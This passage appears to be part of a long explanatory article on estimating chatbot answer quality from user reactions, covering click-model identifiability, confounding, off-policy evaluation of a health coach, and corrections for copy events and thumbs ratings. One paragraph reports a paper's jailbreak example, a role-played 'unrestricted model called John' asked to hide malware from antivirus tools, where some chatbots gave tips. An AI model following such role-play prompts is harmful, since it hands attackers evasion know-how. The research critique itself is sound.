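In Oosterhuis's example, items A and B join ranks 1 and 2, and items C and D join ranks 3 and 4. The graph is disconnected because no line runs between the two pairs of ranks. If the engine also showed C at rank 2, lines would join rank 2 to ranks 3 and 4, and the graph would be connected. Ranks 1 and 4 would then be linked through rank 2, even if no item appeared at both.

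To see why a connected graph is enough, take an item x that has appeared at ranks 1 and 2. The equation above holds at both ranks, and rearranging it gives:

o′(1) / o(1) = r(x) / r′(x) = o′(2) / o(2)

The alternative examination rates therefore differ from the true ones by the same factor at both ranks. If another item links ranks 2 and 3, that factor also applies at rank 3, and so on along every line. In a connected graph, the same factor applies at every rank, and this factor is the C in the definition.

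If the graph has two separate parts, doubling every relevance and halving every examination rate in one part leaves all click rates the same, but it can change the relevance order of items from different parts.

Chen and colleagues simulated a click log whose graph had two unconnected parts and applied three standard methods for correcting position bias. All three predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58 to 0.83. Adding one swap to join the parts raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1. Collecting more clicks without the swap did not help.

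A graph with K separate parts needs only K − 1 swaps, far fewer than search engines' traditional random reordering requires. When swaps are impossible, the operator can assume that users give two similar positions equal attention and treat them as one. This gave a correlation of 0.975 in the same simulation, but the error grows with the true difference in attention between the two positions.

Two widely used research datasets passed the test when position was the only display condition. But other conditions, such as the type of result, can also affect attention, and each combination of conditions needs its own dot in the graph. Adding 20 artificial conditions disconnected one dataset's graph, and adding 200 disconnected the other's. A log of real searches contained 20,704 combinations of position and result type, and its graph split into 2,900 parts. Modeling more influences on attention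 makes a click model more realistic but can make it impossible to determine relevance from clicks.

### Two-tower models and similar items

Companies often estimate relevance from an item's features instead of treating each item separately. A two-tower model, which Bendersky (2022), in *Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank*, describes as a common technique, does this with two neural networks. The relevance tower receives features of the query and the item, such as how well their words match. The bias tower receives features of the display, such as the position. The model adds their outputs and converts the sum into a probability:

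P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

After training, the company ranks items by the relevance score alone.

The ambiguity remains when a model adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities. A click rate of 25 percent corresponds to a total score of about −1.1, which could come entirely from the position or entirely from the page.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar items can replace exact swaps. Suppose an engine always shows one lentil soup recipe at rank 1 and another, with almost the same features, at rank 2. If relevance changes smoothly with the features, the recipes must be about equally relevant, so any large difference in clicks comes from the position. A line in the graph can therefore join two positions whose items have overlapping features, even if no item has appeared at both.

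The proof resembles the one for swaps. Suppose two sets of scores fit the clicks equally well. At any rank k, the two relevance scores of an item must differ by some amount Δₖ, which the position scores cancel out. Now take an item with features x₁ at rank 1 and an item with features x₂ at rank 2. Smoothness means that a relevance score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between features. The gap between two such scores can therefore change by at most twice that:

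|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L × (distance between x₁ and x₂)

If L is 1 and the items are 0.05 apart, Δ₁ and Δ₂ differ by at most 0.1, which changes the odds of a click by about 10 percent. If the items have identical features, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal. In a connected graph, the same reasoning extends from one rank to the next, although small errors can add up. Setting the position score of rank 1 to zero removes the last ambiguity.

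In a simulation with a million searches, Hager and colleagues recovered the true position bias this way from rankings that never changed. A model that learned a separate relevance for each item could not recover it from the same rankings and needed items to swap positions.

In real data, it may be hard to find two items that are close on all of a model's features, and it gets harder as the model uses more of them. Large neural networks can also give very different scores to similar items, which weakens the smoothness assumption. Using fewer features or a simpler network helps with both problems, but the model may then be too crude to describe how users behave.

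### How the old ranking affects the new one

The logging policy, which decided what users saw, determines which positions share items or features. Hager and colleagues also asked whether the policy distorts the estimates when the graph is connected. Training gives more weight to combinations of item and position that the policy displayed often. This weighting does not change the estimates if the model can match the true click rate of every combination. Similarly, if points lie exactly on a straight line, the fitted line is the same however often each point is counted.

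If the points lie on a curve, though, a straight line will follow the points that carry the most weight. Hager and colleagues show that a model too simple for its users has the same weakness, because the policy can make the model's estimates worse when the model's errors are related to where the policy places items. In their simulations, this happened when a simple model had to describe complicated preferences, and when the policy used features that the model lacked. The errors grew as the ranking became less random, and putting the best items at the bottom increased them as much as putting those items at the top.

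Missing features could easily be a problem for an assistant. Suppose a classifier flags risky questions, and the operator displays a warning banner above their answers. If the click model does not receive the classifier's output, it may attribute the additional complaints about those answers to the banner.

An earlier explanation was confounding. Zhang and Bendersky (2023) point out in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* that a good ranking puts relevant items at the top, so position carries information about relevance. The bias tower can then absorb some of what the relevance tower should learn. They proposed two remedies and found a significant increase in clicks in a four-week test on a popular web store.

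Hager and colleagues accept that strong rankings can lead to worse models, but they dispute this explanation. A two-tower model already includes both position and item features, so a correlation between them should not bias it. On a conference poster, they call the earlier results "mostly a simulation artifact", and they attribute them mainly to ranking items by expert ratings. The item features cannot fully predict those ratings, so the ranking policy used information the model lacked. When they replaced the ratings with a ranking learned from the features, most of the effect disappeared.

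That cannot be true of the web store test. But more clicks do not show that confounding was the cause, since a remedy for confounding might also help a model that is too simple. De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, looked for confounding in Baidu's real logs. An ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375 against expert ratings, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It scored 0.369 with one of Zhang and Bendersky's remedies and 0.366 with a remedy from other researchers. A model with no correction also scored 0.366. This is only moderate evidence against confounding, because Baidu's ranking, which de Haan and Hager had to reconstruct, scored 0.353, compared with 0.317 for random order. Position may therefore have carried little information about relevance.

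Hager and colleagues reduce the influence of the logging policy by giving each display a weight of one divided by the probability that the engine would show that item at that position. If an engine shows an item at rank 1 in 90 percent of searches and at rank 5 in the rest, each display at rank 1 gets a weight of about 1.1 and each display at rank 5 a weight of 10, so the two positions have equal total weight in training. These weights correct for where the engine places items, unlike the inverse propensity weighting described earlier, which corrects for where users look.

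In the simulations, the weights removed the error the policy added but not the error caused by the model's simplicity. They did not help when the ranking never changed, because an item that never appears at rank 5 has no displays there to weight. Hager and colleagues recommend improving the model first and checking whether its errors are related to where the old system placed items.

### An assistant that shows one answer

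A chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, always in the same place, passes the graph test if position is the only thing that affects what users notice, because a graph with a single dot is connected. But device, layout and turn number can also affect what users notice. Hager and colleagues calculate that five positions, three types of content and two types of device already make 30 combinations, all of which have to connect.

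A chatbot's answers might appear under just four conditions: a first or later turn, on a phone or a desktop computer. The chatbot writes a new answer each time, so no answer appears under two conditions, and the graph is four dots with no lines between them. If phone users complain half as often as desktop users, they may be overlooking half of the problems, or they may be getting better answers because they ask easier questions.

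In the extreme case, every conversation has its own circumstances and therefore its own dot. Chen and colleagues describe the equivalent in search, where a model could rate every item as equally relevant, attribute all differences in clicks to the circumstances, and still fit the data perfectly.

Similar answers could link otherwise disconnected data, as the two soup recipes did, if whatever drives reactions changes smoothly with the answers' features. This is plausible for approval, since people probably like two nearly identical answers about equally, but much less plausible for harm. An answer that recommends 400 milligrams of ibuprofen and one that recommends 4000 differ by a single zero, and a model that treated them as interchangeable would miss the difference in harm.

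The operator can also create the missing lines deliberately:

- **Varied layout.** The operator can save an answer and show it to some users in full and to others with its second half folded away, choosing at random. The answer then joins the two layouts, which also helps to interpret reactions to other answers shown in either one.
- **Random order in comparisons.** Showing the same pair of answers in both orders joins the left and right positions. If each pair appears only once, assigning sides at random at least ensures that similar answers turn up on both sides.
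- **Regenerated answers.** A user who asks for another answer sees two responses to the same prompt. But the second is usually new text, so it joins nothing, and people who ask for it were often unhappy with the first. The operator would have to save both answers and randomly choose which one other users with the same prompt see first. Each answer would then appear both as a first attempt and as a replacement.

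Some conditions are hard to connect even with saved answers. The theorem assumes that an item is equally relevant wherever it appears, which is rarely true of a reply moved to another turn. People also choose their own devices, and phone users may want shorter answers.

Each link takes more displays to establish when reactions are rare. According to a formula from Chen and colleagues, the number of displays needed to compare two conditions with a given precision is proportional to 1/a + 1/b − 2, where a and b are the reaction rates. This expression equals 2.5 for clicks at rates of 50 and 40 percent and 2,248 for complaints at rates of 0.1 and 0.08 percent, so the operator would need about 900 times as many displays to compare complaints.

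### What a connected graph recovers

Even if an operator could fully account for position, a reaction might still be ambiguous. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models searchers who weigh the effort of looking at another result against what they expect to find. Someone who stops after the first result may have found what they wanted, or may have found it so poor that the rest of the page did not seem worth the effort. Collecting more data on how far people looked would not separate these cases, but a purchase would show that the searcher had chosen something.

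Ma also uses the model to estimate relevance from how far people looked. On Baidu's logs, the resulting rankings were closer to expert ratings than those from comparable models trained on clicks. Assumptions about behavior can therefore make up for some missing data, but the results then depend on people behaving roughly as assumed.

In the theorem, relevance means only the chance that someone who sees an item will react to it. For clicks, this can be far from what an expert would value. De Haan and Hager trained a model on a much smaller set of expert ratings, and it scored 0.539, compared with 0.375 for the two-tower model trained on clicks. If the reaction is a thumbs-up, a connected graph makes it possible to recover the chance that users will approve of a response, and working instructions for tracking a former partner's phone could score very highly on that measure.

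If the reaction is a complaint, the operator can use the graph to estimate how likely readers are to complain, but that still depends on whether they recognize the harm. If the ibuprofen answer leaves out the kidney warning, the operator could show it in every layout, connect the whole graph and correctly estimate that almost nobody who reads it complains.

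## Confounding: reactions to a health-coaching chatbot

An operator can separate the effect of layout from that of the answer by showing the same answer in several layouts. But most comparisons that matter are between different answers, which usually go to different people with different questions. If one chatbot gets more complaints than another, the cause may be its users or their questions rather than its answers.

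### What influences both the answer and the reaction

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. An operator cares about the arrow from the response to the user's reaction. A confounder has arrows to both the response and the reaction.

Task difficulty is an obvious confounder, because hard questions tend to get worse answers and people also reword them more, since they are hard to put clearly. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analyzed more than 84,000 conversations about health and finance. In the finance conversations, the odds of a repeated prompt were 2.13 times as high for complex research, even after adjusting for features such as the length and readability of the answers. That would raise a 10 percent chance of repetition to about 19 percent.

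Temperament works like the stress of the developers mentioned earlier, since impatient users may both write vaguer requests and complain sooner.

Conversation length is harder to handle because it partly depends on earlier answers. Suppose a model's poor early answers drive away impatient users. By the fifth turn only patient users remain, and they rarely complain, so the poor early answers make the model look good at that point.

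Waiting time depends on both the question and the answer, since long answers take longer to generate. Researchers should correct for it when comparing the texts of two answers, but not when comparing two services, because the wait is part of the service.

### A comparison that reverses

Suppose an operator sends most easy tasks to model A and most hard ones to model B, then counts how often users rephrase.

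| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: number of tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model A: rephrased | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Model B: number of tasks | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Model B: rephrased | 8 (8%) | 315 (35%) | 323 (32.3%) |

Model B looks far worse overall, but it has the lower rate on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To compare the models fairly, the operator can give both the same mix of tasks. With half easy and half hard tasks, A's rate would be (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 percent and B's would be (8 + 35) / 2 = 21.5 percent.

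Real data show a milder version. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software projects accepted code changes proposed by AI agents. Projects accepted 77.9 percent of the changes from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6 percent of those from Devin. Devin led on changes to tests, 64.7 to 59.6 percent, but that gap was not statistically significant. Codex led on bug fixes, 83.0 to 45.6 percent, so an easier mix of tasks can't explain all of its overall lead.

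### Seven students and a health coach

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studies a chatbot that analyzes people's Apple Health data and can use tools to run code, search the web and send email reminders. Seven students talked to it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 responses from 1 to 5 stars.

The ratings averaged 4.36 in the first five turns and 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The coach may have become worse as conversations went on, or the late turns may contain more ratings from students who rate harshly. Students with less confidence in their ability to reach their goals gave lower ratings, averaging 3.9 stars against 4.3, and tended to have longer conversations, so the average could fall even if nobody's opinion changed. Ozolcer and Bae estimate that differences between students account for only 1.6 percent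 of the variation in ratings, which counts against the second explanation, but seven people are too few to tell which is correct.

The study also found a correlation of −0.18 between ratings and the time the coach took to answer, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Responses that took less than 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. The paper discusses response time as implicit feedback, although it is a measure of the coach's speed, not the student's.

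Even this weak relationship may not be due to the wait. Responses that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the rest. Running code or searching the web probably takes longer, but it can also fail, and responses with a failed tool averaged only 3.58. Students may have disliked the failures, or the questions that needed a tool may have been harder.

Experiments that vary only the wait get different results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. People who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did. The number of prompts participants sent depended on the type of task, and the delay had no detectable effect on it.

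Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used accidental delays on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When a provider was busy, answers of the same length took longer to arrive. Slower answers did not detectably gain or lose votes, but doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1 percent. This design assumes that a busy provider affects visitors only through the delay. That is not quite true, because answers on busy days also contained slightly less of the models' displayed reasoning.

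### Estimating how a different coach would have scored

Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know whether the coach should use tools more or less often. They used off-policy evaluation, which uses old logs to estimate how a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have performed.

Suppose the log contains 100 simple turns and 100 complex ones, and we want the average rating for a coach that always uses a tool. The real coach used a tool on 20 simple turns, which averaged 3 stars, and on 80 complex turns, which averaged 4.5. The plain average of these 100 ratings, 4.2, is too high because the coach used tools mostly on complex turns, where students liked the results more.

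Self-normalized inverse propensity weighting (SNIPS) corrects for this. Each turn gets a weight w, which is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old one would. Simple turns with a tool get a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, complex turns with a tool get 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and turns without a tool get 0. The estimate is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by the sum of the weights:

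(20 × 5 × 3 + 80 × 1.25 × 4.5) / (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) = 750 / 200 = 3.75 stars

Ordinary inverse propensity weighting divides by the number of turns instead. If the coach had happened to use a tool on 25 simple turns, the weights would add up to 225. If every tool response got 5 stars, the ordinary estimate would then be 5 × 225 / 200 = 5.6 stars, which is impossible, while SNIPS would give 5. SNIPS is more stable but slightly biased in small samples.

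Like the weighting of clicks, SNIPS works only if its probabilities are correct and the ones it divides by are above zero. The log must also include everything that influenced both the choice of tool and the rating. If the coach used tools more for anxious students, and anxious students rate harshly, weights that don't account for anxiety will not remove the bias.

The second method, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), starts with a model that predicts ratings. It then uses the actual ratings to correct the model's errors:

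V = average over all turns of [q(x, new) + (m / p) × w × (r − q(x, a))]

Here q(x, new) is the predicted rating in situation x under the new policy, and q(x, a) is the predicted rating for the recorded action a. The actual rating is r, m is 1 if the student rated the response and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of a rating.

Suppose the model predicts 4 stars for every tool response on a simple turn, but the true average is 3. If students rate 80 percent of responses, 16 of the 20 tool responses have ratings. Each rating contributes an average correction of (1 / 0.8) × 5 × (3 − 4) = −6.25. These add up to −100, or −1 for each of the 100 simple turns, which lowers the estimate from 4 to the correct 3.

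AIPW is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right. If the predictions are right, the errors average out to zero whatever the weights. If the probabilities of using a tool and of getting a rating are right, the correction removes the model's error, as it did here. An unrecorded confounder, such as the students' anxiety, can make both parts wrong at once.

### What the pilot supports

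Ozolcer and Bae used SNIPS to estimate a score based on tool successes and features such as speed and clarity, and AIPW to estimate satisfaction. They then combined the two, giving satisfaction more weight for students with low health literacy. A coach that always used a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95 percent interval 0.001 to 0.524). A coach that never used one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). These intervals overlap, and Ozolcer and Bae don't report an interval for the difference. When the two parts were scored separately, without the literacy weights, the coach that never used a tool scored slightly higher on both.

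The average also conceals large differences between groups. This table shows the estimated change from never using a tool to always using one:

| Health literacy | Confidence in reaching goals | Change in tool and engagement score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

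Ozolcer and Bae conclude that heavy tool use harms confident students with low health literacy. By "harm" they mean lower scores; the study did not measure anyone's health. With seven students in four groups, at least one group had at most one member. The differences between groups could therefore reflect differences between individuals, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them.

Even the intervals for the averages are probably too narrow. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the 23 sessions, although several sessions came from the same student. They also had to estimate the coach's probability of using a tool, because the coach had not recorded it, and their estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. In the example above, if the true probability on simple turns were 36 percent instead of 20, the correct weight would be 2.8 instead of 5.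 The methods also treat each turn separately, so they ignore how using a tool changes the rest of the conversation.

The pilot is a reason to report results by group and to test tool use in a larger trial, but it is not enough to decide which students should get tools.

Off-policy evaluation is better suited to choosing a tool than to choosing whole responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If a new model is 5 percent more likely than the old one to write each of 200 tokens, the response gets a weight of about 17,000. *OTROPE* (2026) adds that companies selling access to a model often do not reveal these probabilities.

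*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that SNIPS ranked pairs of chatbot versions correctly only 38 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Generating new responses and grading them with a calibrated LLM judge gave the correct order 94 percent of the time, and a doubly robust method did no better. The correct order came from a stronger language model, so the test doesn't show how well any of these methods predict what users think.

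### Comparing the remedies

Stratifying, as in the example of models A and B, is the easiest remedy to check. But an operator can't stratify by many factors without leaving too few conversations in each group. Stratifying by something the response affects, such as the final length of the conversation, is also a mistake.

Statistical adjustment can handle more factors. Wang and colleagues used a regression that accounted for topic, the user's aim, message length and multiple conversations from the same person. The odds of a repeated prompt in finance conversations were still about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT. Gemini may have given worse answers, but people chose their own chatbot, so its users may have differed from ChatGPT's in ways the data did not record. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) instead matched chat turns with similar histories, then compared what users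 did next. Because unrecorded differences could remain, it calls its results adjusted associations, not causal effects.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. In the example, users rephrased 40 percent of model A's hard tasks and 35 percent of model B's. Suppose that patient users rephrase 30 percent of hard tasks and impatient users 50 percent, whichever model answers. If half of A's users but only a quarter of B's were impatient, the rates would be 40 and 35 percent even though the models were equally good. That imbalance is plausible if people choose their own model, but much less so if the server assigns whichever model is free.

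Randomly assigning the response removes confounding from both recorded and unrecorded factors, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the number of users grows. It costs more than analyzing old logs, and some users get the worse response. To learn whether a coach helps at all, researchers also need a separate comparison group. In a four-week field study of another health coach, about half of the 54 participants used a version without a language model (Stanford University, 2026).

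### What random assignment settles

Random assignment shows the effect of what the researcher assigned, which may not be the effect of interest. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. The experiment can show the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of a rude conversation, because the users' personalities also affected how rude their conversations were. Similarly, an operator who randomizes the first answer but then compares only the conversations that became long or hostile reintroduces confounding.

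The effect on behavior may also have little to do with what the answer says. The French website randomly showed some visitors either a new answer that appeared gradually or a stored one that appeared almost at once. Appearing at once lowered an answer's chance of winning a non-tied vote by 25.8 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues compared showings of the same text, voters called it incorrect 7 points more often when it appeared at once.

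Suppose an operator randomly adds the kidney warning to half of the answers about ibuprofen, and users who get the warning send a second message 15 percentage points more often. If the experiment is large enough, the operator knows that the warning caused the extra messages, but not why users sent them. Some users may be asking whether their kidneys are healthy enough, others may be annoyed that the answer did not simply say yes, and a few may want a way around the warning. An operator who counted second messages as a sign of failure would remove the warning.

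## Users who do not react: correcting copy events and thumbs ratings

Counting second messages also leaves out everyone who sends only one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThoughtTrace* that more than 60 percent of the conversations in WildChat consist of one message and one answer. Ratings cover even fewer users. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of a research assistant rated fewer than 2 percent of its reports.

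An operator who ignores silent users assumes that they feel the same as those who react, and one who counts silence as dislike assumes that everyone who likes an answer shows it. Two recent papers, one on copying and one on thumbs ratings, try to avoid both assumptions.

### Positive and unlabeled data

If a user copies an answer, the user probably liked it. If the user doesn't copy it, the answer may have been bad, or the user may have had no reason to paste it. Researchers call such data positive and unlabeled, because some cases have a positive label and the rest have none. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A diagnosis shows that a patient has a disease, but a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

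The usual simplifying assumption is that every positive case is equally likely to get a label. Suppose doctors diagnose half of the people who have a certain disease, whoever they are. If 3 percent of a town's adults have a diagnosis, 6 percent have the disease. The figure of one half has to come from outside the records, which are consistent with any disease rate from 3 percent upward. The assumption is also often false. Bekker and colleagues note that people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, and that income and education matter too.

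### How ImplicitRM works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply this idea to chatbots. Several of them work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on behavior such as copying, using this equation:

copy = preference × inclination

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise. Inclination is 1 if the user would copy an answer they liked and 0 otherwise. The user copies the answer only if both are 1. Inclination depends on the situation, since people often copy facts into their notes but rarely copy a line from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it.

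The equation divides users into four groups, only one of which copies. The last column shows a case where 40 percent of users like an answer and 50 percent are inclined to copy, independently of whether they like it. Then 20 percent copy the answer, and the other three groups make up the remaining 80 percent.

| Likes the answer | Inclined to copy | Copies | Share of users who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|
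| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 25% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 37.5% |
| No | No | No | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 37.5% |

ImplicitRM has to estimate preference and inclination, so it uses two neural networks that both read the question and the answer. Training alternates between two steps:

1. ImplicitRM uses the networks' current estimates to calculate how likely each user is to belong to each group, as in the table.
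2. It updates both networks as if those probabilities were correct. In the example, the preference network would treat an uncopied answer as 25 percent liked and 75 percent disliked.

After many rounds, the preference network becomes the reward model.

### Results on simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets in which people or language models had already rated the answers. They divided the answers into liked and disliked, simulated users who copied some of the liked ones, and hid the ratings during training. The table shows how well each reward model predicted the hidden ratings, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

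| Dataset | Basis for "liked" | Silence treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Low severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike did worst when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, it trailed ImplicitRM by about 0.65 when simulated users copied 10 percent of the answers they liked, and by 0.10 when they copied 90 percent. This is good evidence against counting silence as dislike, but ImplicitRM's advantage over the best rival methods is much smaller.

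The researchers also used the reward models from the safety dataset to train two chatbots, then tested them with requests for harmful help, using another language model to judge whether each response was safe. On the HarmBench test, one chatbot's safety score was 84 percent with the reward model that counted no reaction as dislike, 91 percent with the best competing method and 93 percent with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the scores were 77, 84 and 88 percent.

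### What "unbiased" means here

The paper describes ImplicitRM as "theoretically unbiased", based on a theorem that its training objective equals, on average, the one an operator would use if everyone's preferences were known. But the theorem assumes the group probabilities are already correct, and calculating them requires the true preference and inclination.

In the table of four groups, the copy rate is 20 percent because 40 percent of users like the answer and half of those copy it (0.4 × 0.5). The rate would also be 20 percent if only 20 percent of users liked the answer and all of them copied it (0.2 × 1.0), but then everyone who didn't copy the answer would dislike it.

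Alternating between the two steps can't show which pair of values is true. Suppose users copy 20 percent of answers, and the networks start with a 0.4 probability that a user likes an answer and a 0.5 probability that a user who likes it copies it. They then estimate that users liked 25 percent of the uncopied answers, so the new estimate of preference is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, the same as before. If they start with 0.2 and 1.0, they estimate that users liked none of the uncopied answers, and the estimate of preference stays at 0.2.

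Bekker and colleagues published nearly the same alternating procedure in 2018 and warned about its objective. A model can reach zero error on that objective by predicting that everyone likes everything and attributing every missing copy to a lack of inclination to copy. The same is true of ImplicitRM's objective, apart from a small constant in the formula. A low training error is therefore not evidence that the estimated preferences are right.

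Preference and inclination are also interchangeable in the equations. Both networks have the same structure and read the same text, so swapping them leaves the predicted copy rates unchanged. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) show that this ambiguity can remain even under the much stricter assumption that each factor follows a simple S-shaped curve based on a weighted sum of the features. The data then determine both curves, but not which curve belongs to which factor. An operator might learn that one factor rises with an answer's accuracy and the other with its length, and still have to decide which one is preference.

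### Restrictions that would help

Bekker and colleagues solve this by letting inclination depend on fewer features than preference does. The graph test for search results relied on a similar condition, that attention depends only on the position and relevance only on the item.

Suppose an operator assumes that inclination depends only on whether the user wanted facts or a chat, and that everyone likes the best answers of each type.

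| | Copy rate of the best answers | Copy rate of another answer | Estimated preference for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50% | 20% | 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% |
| Chat | 5% | 2% | 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% |

The two other answers turn out to be equally popular, although users copy one of them ten times as often as the other. But if people also copy long answers more often than short ones they like equally, the operator will mistake length for popularity. ImplicitRM can account for length because its inclination network takes the whole answer as input.

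ImplicitRM's good results are probably due partly to the simulation. Wang and colleagues designed the method for situations where inclination varies, but their simulated users were equally likely to copy any answer they liked. This is the simplifying assumption from the medical example, and it is the easiest case for methods of this kind. If some answers are clearly good, their copy rate is also the chance that a user copies any other answer they like.

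The paper also reports that the safety dataset's R² fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when the researchers stopped the inclination network from learning. They conclude that inclination differs between answers. But inclination did not differ between the liked answers in their simulation, so R² may have fallen only because the network was frozen at the wrong constant value.

### Whose preferences the safety experiment used

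In the safety experiment, "liked" meant that an answer had low harm severity, so the simulated users copied only harmless answers. The experiment shows that ImplicitRM can recover safety labels from the behavior of people who want safe answers, but it did not test whether real users prefer them.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the chatbot to invent an unrestricted model called John, who explains how to hide malicious software from antivirus programs. Chatbots trained with two of the other methods refused, then answered as John anyway, and one of them gave technical tips. The chatbot trained with ImplicitRM refused in both roles. But a person who sent this request would be much more likely to copy John's tips than a refusal.

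Correcting for silent users would make this problem worse. Suppose 60 percent of people who receive instructions for tracking a former partner's phone copy them, and three-quarters of all recipients are inclined to copy what they like. A perfect version of ImplicitRM would infer that 0.60 / 0.75 = 80 percent liked the instructions, and would give the instructions a higher reward than a simple count of copies would.

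According to the paper, some copies may be accidental. People may also copy an answer they dislike, for instance to show a friend how wrong it is, so the users who copy may not all be satisfied.

### Reweighting thumbs ratings by topic

Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback and, unlike copying, can show a negative reaction. But an operator still doesn't know what users who gave no rating thought. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to use the few answers that users rated to estimate what share of all answers were good.

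They begin by converting each request into an embedding and grouping similar requests into topics. This helps if users rate some topics more often than others. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations on two topics:

| | Recipes | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 |
| Ratings | 16 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up | 12 (75%) | 10 (25%) |

Only 22 of the 56 ratings (39 percent) are positive, because most ratings concern taxes. Weighting each topic's positive rate by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 percent. Morandi and Viswanathan also use a hierarchical model, which pulls the estimate for a topic with few ratings toward the average of the other topics.

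The weighted figure is right only if satisfied and dissatisfied users who ask about the same topic are equally likely to leave a rating. If people who get bad tax advice rate it more often than people who get good tax advice, 25 percent is too low and weighting doesn't correct the error.

To test several corrections, the researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and treated an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then simulated users who rated some of the answers. In each topic, satisfied users left a rating between 2 and 12 percent of the time, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave one.

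| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | |
| Raw average of ratings | 26.2% | 36 |
| Weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 |
| Four models with weak priors | 30.0% to 84.7% | 22 to 33 |
| Model with informed priors | 54.8% | 8 |

A prior is an assumption about which values are likely before the model receives any data. The informed model's priors were that satisfied users leave a rating about 7 percent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. It had no comparable information about how good the answers were.

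The researchers also varied the maximum ratio between the rates at which dissatisfied and satisfied users leave ratings. At maximum ratios of 3, 10 and 30, the raw average was off by 18, 36 and 43 points, and the informed model by 4, 8 and 13. When both kinds of user were equally likely to leave a rating, the raw average was off by 2.5 points and the informed model by 12.5. The paper's abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the raw average, which leaves out the cases where it did best.

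The informed model did well partly because its priors suited the simulation. Seven percent is the middle of the range from 2 to 12 percent, and the typical ratio in the main test was about 3. An operator whose users behave differently could not expect the same accuracy. The model's 95 percent interval contained the true share in all 50 repetitions of the main test, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide.

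The grouping also discarded nearly half of the answers because their requests did not fit any topic. That may be acceptable for estimating average quality, but an operator looking for harm might find some of the most important cases among the unusual requests.

### Why the ratings fit many levels of quality

The models with weak priors failed because each topic supplies two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, while the model needs three. These are the share of good answers and the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and users rate honestly. All of these explanations fit:

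| Good answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
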